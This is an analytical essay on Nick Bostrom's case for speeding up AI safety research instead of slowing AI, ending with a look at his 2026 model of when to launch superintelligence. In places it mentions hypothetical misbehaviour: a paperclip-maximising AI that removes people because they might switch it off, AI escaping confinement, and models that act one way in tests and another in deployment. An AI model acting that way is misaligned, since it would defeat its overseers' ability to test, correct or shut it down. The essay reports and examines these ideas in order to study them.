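# Can AI safety research catch up with AI capabilities? Nick Bostrom's horse-race image and the dispute over slowing down

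## The horse-race image and the terms it needs

The horse-race image presents the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between two horses. One stands for capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. The other stands for safety research, the work of making those systems behave as intended and checking whether they do. In the image, the capabilities horse is ahead and nobody can slow it by much, so the better hope is to make the safety horse run faster and reach the finish in time.

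The picture illustrates an argument by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival, and he led it until the university closed it in April 2024. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought concerns about very capable AI to readers such as Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as Ough recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025).

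### Three claims in one picture

Accepting the horse-race image means accepting three claims: that AI capabilities are ahead of safety research, that nobody can slow them much, and that safety research must therefore speed up. Bostrom defended all three around the time the book came out, in an interview Miles published as *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*.

Capabilities are "ahead" of safety if, at present speeds, developers will build a system too powerful to control before anyone knows how to control it. The word cannot refer to distance covered, because capabilities and safety have no common unit. Bostrom told Miles that controlling such a system was extremely difficult, though not impossible, and that the solution might not exist by the time someone built the machine. He counted perhaps six people working on it full time. In a 2015 interview, The Register's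 *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*, he made the point about technology in general, saying that "Technology will not wait for us" and that it was not clear to him that human wisdom had "kept pace".

Bostrom's wording on slowing down was more careful than the horse-race image. He called attempts to change the overall rate of progress in computer science, neuroscience and chip manufacturing "likely to be futile", since every small improvement earns somebody money. This claim is about whole fields, so it does not obviously cover a delay by one company or a pause at the very last stage. It is also about what people can do, not what would be best. In the same interview, Bostrom said a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely, then wait another generation or two in case it had overlooked a flaw. His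 own premises therefore give a reader who thinks postponement is feasible a reason to prefer it.

The conclusion that safety research must speed up also assumes that extra effort would make a difference, which the horse-race image leaves out. Extra effort would be unnecessary if the problem were trivial and useless if it were insoluble. Bostrom's critics held both of these views, as Thornhill reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), a profile for the Financial Times. Bostrom thought the problem may be hard but soluble, provided that people start early enough and put enough mathematical talent into it. He added that the case for doing the work holds whether the risk is 1 per cent or 80 per cent.

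Bostrom wants both horses to finish, with safety ahead of capabilities. He told Thornhill that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence. In *Science AMA Series*, a question session on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) said it would be bad news to learn that physics ruled it out.

### The four terms

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, such as playing the board game Go, whatever anyone uses it for. When *Superintelligence* appeared, the prediction was that a computer would need about a decade to beat the best human Go player. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program did so in less than two years, in March 2016. Playing Go is a narrow capability, as are playing chess, ranking search results and transcribing speech, which Bostrom listed in Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* when he described the AI of that period. The horse race concerns general capabilities,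 which let one system learn and carry out many different kinds of task.

In slides from a talk, Bostrom (2017) listed about a dozen technical agendas in safety research, including interpretability (examining a system's internals to work out how it arrives at its answers), adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a system) and corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction, including being switched off). Suppose researchers have a model that answers medical questions well. If they examine its internal computations to learn whether its answers are based on the symptoms or on a guess about what the doctor wants to hear, they are doing safety research. This work doesn't make the model better at medicine, but the researchers may learn that they should not trust it.

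The control problem, which most people in the field now call the alignment problem, is how to ensure that an AI system more capable than people does what its makers intend. Bostrom's standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would have reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips.

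Miles proposed the obvious fix of capping the goal at 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the system would then try to maximise the probability of having made exactly that number. People could still interfere, so it would still have a reason to remove them. After making the thousand paperclips, it could keep recounting them forever, or build a planet-sized counting instrument to be a little more certain. She then suggested human happiness as the goal. Bostrom answered that if happiness means pleasure, the system might put electrodes into everybody's brain. In each case the system works correctly, but the goal its makers wrote down differs from what they wanted.

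There are two broad ways to attack the problem. One is to limit what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the world or withholding information from it. The other is to get its goals right, so that it would be safe even if it escaped. In the conversation that Fitch published as *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that people should rely on getting the goals right and treat confinement as an extra precaution. This matters for the race because engineers could set up confinement quickly, but if Bostrom is right, doing so would not count as finishing.

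The book defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. A system would qualify if it could do physics better than the best physicists and also negotiate, program and plan better than the best people at each of those. It need not think in ways that are alien to us. Bostrom told Fitch that a machine that could do everything people do, only much faster, would already be enough to reshape the world, and he suggested to Thornhill that AI could compress the inventions of the next 40,000 years into the near future.

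### Where the image comes from

No first-hand text has turned up in which Bostrom uses the horse-race image. It is absent from *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's long 2015 profile, and from Martin Ford's interview with him in the book *Architects of Intelligence*. It is also absent from his conversations with Miles, Thornhill and Fitch, and from two later ones, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026) and Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. He may well have used it elsewhere, in a talk or a recent broadcast. Until a source appears, the image is best treated as an illustration of an argument he did make, and no wording of it can be quoted as his.

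Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable that he marks as unfinished. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to help them build their nests. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle objects that they should learn how to tame owls first, but the flock flies off to look for an egg. A few sparrows stay behind to work on owl-taming, which is hard without an owl to practise on, and they fear that the others will come back with an egg before they have finished.

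The fable already contains every element of the horse race: one group with a head start, another working against the clock, and no way to call the flock back. It also includes Scronkfinkle's advice to wait, which the horse race leaves out. Hurrying the owl-tamers is the option left once the flock has ignored him. Bostrom's remarks to Miles follow the same order, starting with postponement, which he gives up only because he thinks it is beyond our powers.

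Bostrom felt he was working against a clock long before he wrote the book. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he recalls thinking since his late teens that philosophy has a deadline, because superintelligent AI or cognitively enhanced people would one day make present efforts obsolete. He therefore preferred questions that it might matter to answer now rather than in a few hundred years. The control problem is a clear example.

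Horses and races also appear elsewhere in the same literature with different meanings. In Bostrom's poem "Requiem" a jet overtakes a rider. In *Superintelligence* he compares human workers with horses, which ploughs and carriages made more productive before tractors and cars replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. That comparison is about what happens to a population when nobody needs its labour, and it would be just as troubling if the control problem were solved.

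Katja Grace describes a "Trojan horse race" on the blog of AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI. In this race, rival cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether treasure or hostile soldiers are inside. She argues that the fact that the cities are rushing does not show that rushing is in anyone's interest.

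Bostrom also helped build a formal model of a different race, which is easily confused with the horse race between safety research and capabilities. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), the competitors are teams of AI developers. Each team wants to finish first and has a motive to skimp on safety precautions because they slow it down.

### What the picture leaves open

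To illustrate the race with invented numbers, suppose that at today's pace developers are ten years from superintelligence and safety researchers are fifteen years from solving the control problem. The solution would then come five years late. It would come on time if safety research went one and a half times as fast, or if capabilities advanced at two-thirds of their present speed. Smaller changes to both would also be enough. If safety research went a quarter faster and capabilities a sixth slower, both would take twelve years.

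The arithmetic does not favour one remedy over another. Bostrom prefers speeding up safety research entirely because of his view of which horse people can influence, and with how few resources. He told The Register that a few more researchers or an extra million dollars would make a visible difference to the control problem, but none that he could see to world peace. The horse-race image includes this view as an assumption, since it gives people no way to control the capabilities horse.

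The image also has no rider. Bostrom's slides put three tasks side by side: solving intelligence, solving "scalable control" and solving AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions under which people develop and use AI. Only the first two appear as horses in the image. If governance can change the speed of the capabilities horse, then the claim that nobody can slow it is partly a political forecast, which events could confirm or refute.

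The calculation also treats the two speeds as independent, which they probably are not. More capable systems give safety researchers something to work on, as an owl would have done for the sparrows. They might also take over part of the work. Bostrom described to Fitch one proposal for leaving the details of human values to the AI, by asking it what people would want if they were wiser and had thought about the question for a very long time. He liked the idea partly because it would leave researchers with less to do and so make them more likely to finish in time. In that case, faster progress in capabilities would also speed up safety research to some extent.

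But progress in capabilities can also make safety research harder. Bostrom told Gulan Media in early 2026 that the most advanced models were beginning to work out that they might have reason to behave one way in a test and another way in deployment. A safety test is less reliable if the system can recognise it as a test, so progress in capabilities can undo finished safety work. It would take measurement to say which of the two effects is larger. Bostrom also hoped that the people who develop AI and the people who work on its safety would "fuse into just one community", and he feared that developers who felt cast as villains would band together and deny that there was any risk. If the communities do fuse, it becomes harder to say whether a given researcher is advancing capabilities or safety.

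Bostrom has described the finish line in two ways. He told Thornhill that the situation to avoid was reaching the brink of human-level machine intelligence with the control problem still unsolved. He told Miles that the point of no return was the arrival of unsafe superintelligence, which nobody could undo. In 2014 it was natural to think of these as nearly the same moment. He has since told Gulan Media that he changed his mind about how long the stage between them lasts, because roughly human-level systems that can hold a conversation have been around for at least several years. That gives safety research more time to catch up than it seemed to have, and real systems to study in the meantime.

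The safety side has no clear finish line. A developer can see that a system outperforms people, but a solution to the control problem may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, which is why Bostrom wanted a generation or two for checking. He later compared the approach to a ship's voyage. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) takes its title from that image, "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth", which means moving quickly towards superintelligence and being ready to slow down over the last stretch. The horse race, as usually described, includes nobody who could slow down the way a ship's captain can.

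## Bostrom's case for speeding up safety work instead of slowing AI

Bostrom built his case for speeding up safety research over nearly two decades, beginning with a paper he wrote in 1997. That paper is mostly about when superintelligence might arrive, with only a few paragraphs on whether anyone would choose to stop it. His argument is easier to follow starting from a more general claim about technology that he published later.

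### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) named this claim the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

His reason is that neglect only postpones a discovery. If nobody funds a line of research, people may still reach the same capability indirectly, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. Bostrom illustrated this by imagining history run a second time, when the Industrial Revolution might come at another time or place, or inventions might arrive in a slow trickle instead. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, adds that it is easier to imagine people having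 made all the same inventions after a hundred thousand years or so.

Bostrom gave two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, alongside ordinary progress in everything else, would be a counterexample of the second kind.

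The conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. Bostrom accepted that research funding can bring one capability forward relative to another, so a delay of fifty years is as compatible with the conjecture as no delay at all. It counts only against the hope that people could leave superintelligence unbuilt for good. The conjecture also applies to methods of controlling superintelligence, because Bostrom used "technology" broadly enough to cover techniques and institutions, even language and double-entry bookkeeping. It therefore implies that people will eventually find such a method if one is possible, provided they survive long enough to keep looking. It leaves open whether the method or superintelligence will come first.

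### Why each improvement pays for the next

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that progress towards superintelligence would be hard to slow because every step brings a large economic payoff. Customers want faster computers and smarter software, along with the medicines, entertainment and relief from dull or dangerous work that these help to provide. Armed forces want AI as well. Because each step is worth taking for its own sake, the industry can move towards superintelligence without anybody aiming at it. Bostrom also saw no natural stopping point where an opponent could plausibly say "hither but not further".

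Bostrom told Khatchadourian that a one-per-cent improvement to an algorithm that recommends books on Amazon is worth a lot of money, so somebody has a financial reason to look for the next improvement. To Miles, he mentioned people who design energy-efficient chips to make phone batteries last longer, without thinking about the long-term effects.

The history of computer hardware supports him. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion, and from this Bostrom calculated that the best machines would reach that speed between 2004 and 2008. In a postscript of October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion. Such machines were often built for purposes other than AI. The US government ordered one for work on its nuclear weapons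 stockpile, and IBM designed Blue Gene to study how proteins fold. Demand had kept the hardware on schedule but not the software, and in the same postscript Bostrom could point to no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

His paper also quotes a passage from Moravec that provides evidence on the other side. In the mid-1960s, lavish defence funding gave AI researchers access to $10 million supercomputers. Funding then fell about as fast as computers became cheaper, and by the late 1980s researchers were using $10,000 machines. For several decades, advanced AI programs ran on much the same computing power, which Moravec compared to that of an insect's brain. Although nobody intended this as a safety measure, it shows that the pull depends on whether someone will pay, and a law that made AI less profitable might have some of the same effect.

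Bostrom expected the demand for better AI to overpower any resistance until AI reached human level. He was less sure about progress beyond that point, because strong political forces might oppose work on a superintelligence that could threaten the supremacy or even the survival of the human species. Those forces would still have to agree on a ban and enforce it against people driven by profit, curiosity, ideology or the desire for what a superintelligence could give its creators. Others might not mind if machines gradually replaced biological humans. In the body of the paper, Bostrom wrote only that development "might well continue anyway", but he concluded more firmly that if there is no way to guarantee that superior machine intellects will never harm people, "then they will probably be created nevertheless".

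That is a forecast about human behaviour, and Bostrom offered little evidence for it beyond his list of motives. In 2015 he had the chance to ask Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), about his own motives. Hinton, who was then working for Google, gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London where Bostrom also spoke, and Khatchadourian listened to their conversation afterwards. Hinton did not expect anyone to achieve AI before 2070, and he placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people.

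Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian compared this to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb, that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it only after they succeed.

Hinton's remark at a conference is weak evidence about his whole profession, but it shows that curiosity, one of the motives on Bostrom's 1998 list, can drive someone who expects harm to follow. Making AI unprofitable would not remove that motive, although a curious researcher would still need an employer to pay for the computers. Solving the control problem would not remove Hinton's particular fear either, because a government that wants to terrorise people could use a system that does exactly what its makers intended.

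### Why safety might finish second

The pull towards better AI would be less alarming if the control problem were quick to solve. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom worries that solving it will take longer than building the AI.

He also expected little warning of superintelligence. Researchers might work for decades to bring a system up to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, and then the "village idiot". But the village idiot's brain is almost identical to a scientific genius's, so engineers might find the remaining step trivial. Progress could look slow and harmless until developers were one step away from something "radically superintelligent". Anyone who had put off work on the control problem until AI looked dangerous would then have very little time left.

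Experts' forecasts were little help in judging how much time there was. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that could caption photographs, with results such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations by a system that did not understand what it saw, but he admitted to Khatchadourian that human intelligence might be the same thing.

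Bostrom's comparison of the two durations was also a judgement, since nobody had a plan for solving the control problem that could be used to estimate how long it would take. His count of about six full-time researchers shows that people had neglected the problem, but not that it was hard, because work on almost any problem would go slowly with six people.

### Differential technological development

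If most technologies will eventually be developed, and their effects depend partly on which arrive first, it makes sense to try to influence the order. Bostrom (2002) introduced this strategy in *Existential Risks* as "differential technological development" and applied it to AI twelve years later in *Superintelligence*. It means delaying harmful technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against such threats.

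Bostrom rejected the objection that the effort is futile because every feasible technology gets developed eventually. The objection confuses whether a technology arrives with when it arrives, and the timing of a protective technology can be a matter of life and death. He added in 2002 that how much "we" can affect the rate and sequence of development depends on who "we" are. A single foundation can pay for some extra researchers, but slowing a whole industry would take governments, probably several of them.

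In *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom told the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy how faster progress in several technologies might affect the risk to human survival. He thought nanotechnology would probably increase the risk, partly because better hardware could make AI arrive sooner. Medical technology and human enhancement seemed likely to reduce it. He was less sure about neuroscience, because a map of the brain's connections might speed up AI development or push it in a brain-like direction that could be more dangerous. Within AI, he thought safety was the subfield where faster progress would most clearly help.

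He also warned that funding can backfire. If one funder backs a narrow subfield of bioengineering that reduces risk, other funders may move their money to a neighbouring subfield that increases it. In *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a paper prepared at Bostrom's institute, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later considered when and how anyone could put the strategy into practice.

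Slowing dangerous technology is half of the strategy. The overview *Differential technological development* reproduces Bostrom's 2019 wording, which begins with "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and then turns to acceleration. The principle alone therefore gives no reason to prefer speeding up safety research to slowing capabilities. Bostrom's preference for speeding up safety research needs a further argument about what people can change.

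### The arithmetic of the two speeds

A small calculation makes clear what that argument has to establish. Neither the formula nor the invented figures below are Bostrom's. Let C be the work that remains before developers have superintelligence, and S the work that remains before researchers have solved the control problem. Let v_c and v_s be the speeds at which they are getting through it. Safety arrives in time if

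S/v_s ≤ C/v_c

The comparison here does not require a common unit of work, because dividing the amount of each kind by its own speed gives a number of years.

Suppose that at present speeds safety research needs 10 years and capabilities research needs 6. Safety research will finish on time if it goes about 1.67 times as fast (10/6), or if capabilities advance at 60% of their present speed.

Speeding up safety research and slowing capabilities would both let safety research finish before superintelligence arrives, but it arrives after 6 years if only safety research speeds up and after 10 if only capabilities slow down. Waiting has downsides, which Bostrom weighs in his 2026 calculation of how long to wait. Leaving those aside, the advice to speed up safety research depends on whether that is easier than slowing capabilities.

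Extra staff rarely speed up research in proportion to their number, since they duplicate some of each other's work and the easiest ideas are found first. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of staff, safety research needs about 2.8 (1.67 squared) times as many people to go 1.67 times as fast. Starting from Bostrom's figure of six people, it would have to add eleven, for a total of seventeen. By the same rule, slowing capabilities research to 0.6 of its speed means keeping 36 per cent of its staff. If 10,000 people work on capabilities, 6,400 would have to stop.

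Bostrom's case is most persuasive here, because one donor could pay eleven salaries, while the 6,400 would have to stop more or less together. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, the problem behind the race model Bostrom built with Armstrong and Shulman. Speaking to Miles, he cited global warming as a sign of how poorly people handle such problems. The physics is straightforward and anyone can measure the rising temperature, yet he thought the world was not dealing with it very well.

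Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would be substantially positive on balance, even if faster AI development were harmful in itself, because the safety field was so much smaller. The square-root rule supports this when the safety field is small. If safety has 50 people and capabilities has 10,000, adding 100 to each makes safety research 1.73 times as fast, so it needs about 5.8 years. Capabilities research becomes half a per cent faster and still needs almost 6.

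If the safety field starts with 1,000 people, adding 100 more speeds up the work by only 5 per cent. The work then takes 9.5 years and finishes far too late. Closing the gap would take about 1,800 new researchers. The easy gains Bostrom described were available because the field was tiny, and they shrink as it grows.

The number of safety researchers is only a rough guide to how fast the field is progressing. Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that AI researchers rebranding their long-standing work as safety would be less useful than new ideas from people who knew the safety literature. He suggested that funders might do better to pick capable people than promising projects, perhaps supporting them for two years and then evaluating their progress. He also advised philanthropists to favour problems that arise only with human-level or superintelligent AI, since research with near-term uses would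 probably get funded anyway.

He and Miles discussed a much slower way to raise v_s. Genetic selection during in-vitro fertilisation might produce a cohort of more intelligent people who could work on the control problem. That would help only if superintelligence did not arrive before the second half of the century, so this way of speeding up safety work depends on slow progress in capabilities.

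Some safety work may be impossible to speed up. Suppose that 7 of safety's 10 years consist of steps that must follow one another, such as trying a method, watching how it fails and designing the next. Safety would then take at least 7 years, however many researchers and however much money it had, while capabilities would need only 6. Someone would have to slow capabilities by at least a seventh for safety to be ready in time. Hiring more people also could not shorten the generation or two that Bostrom wanted for checking.

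### Agar's objection

The calculation treats the speeds of AI progress and safety work as separate. But Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argued that the solution to the control problem will come out of ordinary progress in AI, so any delay in AI would also delay the solution.

Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, accepted that nobody had solved the control problem, but he thought people could reasonably expect to solve it because they knew roughly where the answer would come from. He compared it to improving the batteries in electric cars. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on a single charge. Even if nobody yet knew how to make a battery that would last for 600, designers had only to continue the kind of work they were already doing, and a city could sensibly plan its charging stations on the assumption that they would succeed.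 It would not be sensible to build a cage for a live Tyrannosaurus in the hope that someone will invent a time machine, because no existing technology points towards one.

Agar's main reason was that AI systems will become competent agents only gradually. Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a visit there. Agar expected the first systems that act on their own to be clumsy and their bad behaviour to be obvious. If a floor-cleaning robot begins to ram human-sized objects, its makers will notice and correct it. A clumsy system that tried to start a nuclear war would lack the practical knowledge to outwit the people who control the weapons. Engineers would get many attempts at setting the right goals, and a community of other AI systems would keep any dangerous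 one in check.

Agar conceded that continuing with AI raises the risk of extinction by this route from zero to low. He thought the benefits justified the added risk, much as the benefits of a morning jog can justify a brief rise in the risk of a heart attack. His example of a benefit was a program that finds patterns in vast amounts of data about cancer and its treatment.

In terms of the two speeds, he claims that v_s is a fixed multiple of v_c. Halving v_c would therefore halve v_s, and both kinds of work would take twice as long. The order of arrival would stay the same, so slowing AI would not help safety arrive first. If only half of safety's speed comes from progress in capabilities, slowing does help, but the slowdown has to be larger than if the two speeds were independent. In the example with 10 and 6 years, capabilities would have to drop to 43 per cent of their present speed instead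 of 60, and both would take 14 years. Hiring also becomes more expensive, because new staff can speed up only the half that safety researchers contribute themselves. They would have to make that half 2.3 times as fast, which under the square-root rule takes about 5.4 times the staff.

Bostrom's practical advice was to speed up research on control, though Agar took him to be urging delay. Agar's argument is weaker against that advice because, even if Agar is right, the extra research would be unnecessary but not harmful. He even allowed that it is good for some people to worry about superintelligence, as it is good for some to worry about an invasion from space.

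Agar's argument works only if mistakes stay visible and correctable for long enough. Bostrom's village idiot example suggests that the clumsy stage might be short. A system that behaves well only in tests also doesn't show its faults the way the floor-cleaning robot does. Agar expected programmers to find and rewrite the faulty lines of code, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data and has no such lines. In Agar's favour, Bostrom now describes a longer stage around human level, which would give engineers more attempts to correct mistakes.

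Bostrom had responded to both this kind of optimism and its opposite before Agar's paper appeared. Khatchadourian recounts that at the Royal Society meeting, an audience member objected that people cannot control even basic computer worms, and that they would end up working with AI, or for it, but not necessarily containing it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated, because some people think the problem is hopeless and others expect it to solve itself, and both views imply that "we don't have to make any effort now".

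The complaint that both views are convenient is fair, but a convenient view can still be true. Agar gave reasons for his, and showing that it excuses inaction doesn't refute them. The reply works better as advice to somebody who is unsure. Suppose she thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the problem is hopeless, a 45 per cent chance that it will solve itself, and a 10 per cent chance that it is hard but soluble with enough early work. Extra safety research would make no difference in the first two cases, but it could decide the outcome in the third, and trying took few resources when the whole field was six people.

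However, her uncertainty does not favour safety research over slowing AI. If the problem is hopeless, no amount of research will help, but every year without superintelligence is still a year gained. The more likely she thinks it is that the problem is hopeless, the more reason she has to try to slow AI, even if she agrees with Bostrom that the attempt will probably fail.

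## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of how long to wait

In 2014 Bostrom said that a sane world would delay superintelligence until the control problem was solved, and then for another generation or two. In 2026 he published a calculation in which the best delay is often a few months or a few years.

Bostrom's emphasis had begun to change by November 2023, when Florence Read interviewed him for UnHerd (2023). They talked mostly about existential risk, which he defined as the ways the human story could end prematurely, including getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, he spent roughly the last fifth on a different worry, that people might become so afraid of AI that they never built its most advanced forms. He considered this unlikely but possible. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* quotes him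 from a podcast interview that year, saying that concern about AI was still too low but close to the right level, and that panic might become "like a big wrecking ball".

Some supporters of fast AI development announced that Bostrom regretted his work on AI risk, but this is hard to reconcile with his remark that concern was still too low. He had also told Thornhill years earlier that never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy. Only his fear that public alarm could cause this was new. That fear fits poorly with the claim that nobody can slow capabilities much, because if a panic can stop AI for good, public opinion can affect capabilities, even if only crudely.

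### Whose interests count

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to serve people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the loss of future lives adds nothing to the harm. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts future people, for later work. He also excludes what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He uses "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without defining either precisely, because he thinks the argument doesn't depend on the difference.

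The paper is partly an answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what its makers intended might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a risky heart operation for a patient who will die without one. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but may die in the meantime.

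His first model has only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. On his website Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on the forum LessWrong, the word is "plausible", which suits an estimate this sensitive to its inputs.

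### The formula for waiting

The second model allows for delay. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m1 at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls as safety research advances, at a continuous rate r. After t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

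t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. The table gives the best waiting times for three rates of safety progress and five starting levels of risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
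| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recomputed the model for the LessWrong discussion found the error, and the formula gives 31.4.

The waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished. At moderate risk, they are also short when safety research is very slow, because people would die while waiting for almost no gain in safety. Long waits make sense only when the speed of research is between these extremes, or when the starting risk is very high.

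A launch can still be dangerous even when the calculated wait is short. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months, after which the risk is still 18.6%.

Bostrom then assumes that people care 3% less about each year further into the future. Distant centuries lose most of their value, and the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best course is to launch at once. Adding a moderate reluctance to gamble with one's life brings the wait back up to 1.1 years.

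### A simplified case

A simpler calculation, which is not Bostrom's, makes it easier to see what decides the answer. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate k a year, and that 0.8% of people die each year while everyone waits. The aim is to maximise the expected share of people now alive who live to see a safe launch:

e^(−0.008t) × (1 − 0.2e^(−kt))

The first factor is the share still alive after t years, and the second is the probability that the launch goes well. When the risk is p, waiting slightly longer lowers it at a rate of kp. It also loses people at a rate of 0.008, though those deaths make a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting therefore pays as long as kp is larger than 0.008(1 − p), which means until the risk falls to

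p = 0.008/(k + 0.008)

With k = 0.1, waiting helps until the risk falls to 7.4%, which takes about 10 years. The expected share of people who live to see a safe launch is then 86%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. With k = 0.5, waiting helps until the risk falls to 1.6%, after about 5 years, and the share rises to 95%. With k = 0.02, the threshold is 29%, which is above the starting risk, so waiting never helps. A ten-year delay would reduce the share from 80% to 77%. Waiting helps only if k is above 0.032.

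The pace of safety progress determines both whether to wait and how much people gain by waiting. A higher starting risk would lengthen the wait but not change the risk at which people launch. With k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, people would wait 19 years instead of 10 and still launch at a risk of 7.4%. The calculation also supports Bostrom's older advice to speed up safety research, since raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 halves the wait and makes the launch much safer.

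Bostrom's own formula gives a wait of eight months for nearly the same pace of progress that gives ten years here. Most of the difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom chose 2.5% a year because a constant rate of that size corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate, 22% of the people now alive would be dead in ten years. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are young and will die decades from now, so a constant 2.5% puts far too many deaths in the first decade. A constant 0.8% would be too low later, as the same people age. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% in Bostrom's formula, with nothing else changed, increases the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years.

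Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the effect of changing the death rate is a good reason to follow his advice. The general pattern remains, but the impression that the best delay is usually short holds up less well.

### Why he would hurry first and pause later

The calculations so far are based on safety research progressing at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again after the easier problems are solved. He would therefore put the pause after developers reach AGI and before they deploy it at full scale.

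One of his eight scenarios shows how much the timing matters. AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety research reduces it by 10% a year until then. That leaves a risk of 11.8% when AGI becomes possible. During a pause at that point, the risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause lasts 3.6 months, which reduces the risk to 8.2%. At the pace before AGI, the same reduction would have taken almost three and a half years.

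Bostrom also considers what would be best if somebody could make AGI arrive sooner. In the same scenario, it would be best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Superintelligence would arrive four years earlier, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.2%. He accepts the higher risk because fewer people would die before the launch. However, he doubts that anyone can change the date of AGI by much, and he expects company leaders and policymakers to have more control over the pause.

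Differential technological development would delay the dangerous technology, but in this case the technology should come sooner because the best safety work depends on having it. Agar argued in 2016 that ordinary progress in AI would produce the solution to the control problem, and Bostrom now accepts a limited version of that idea.

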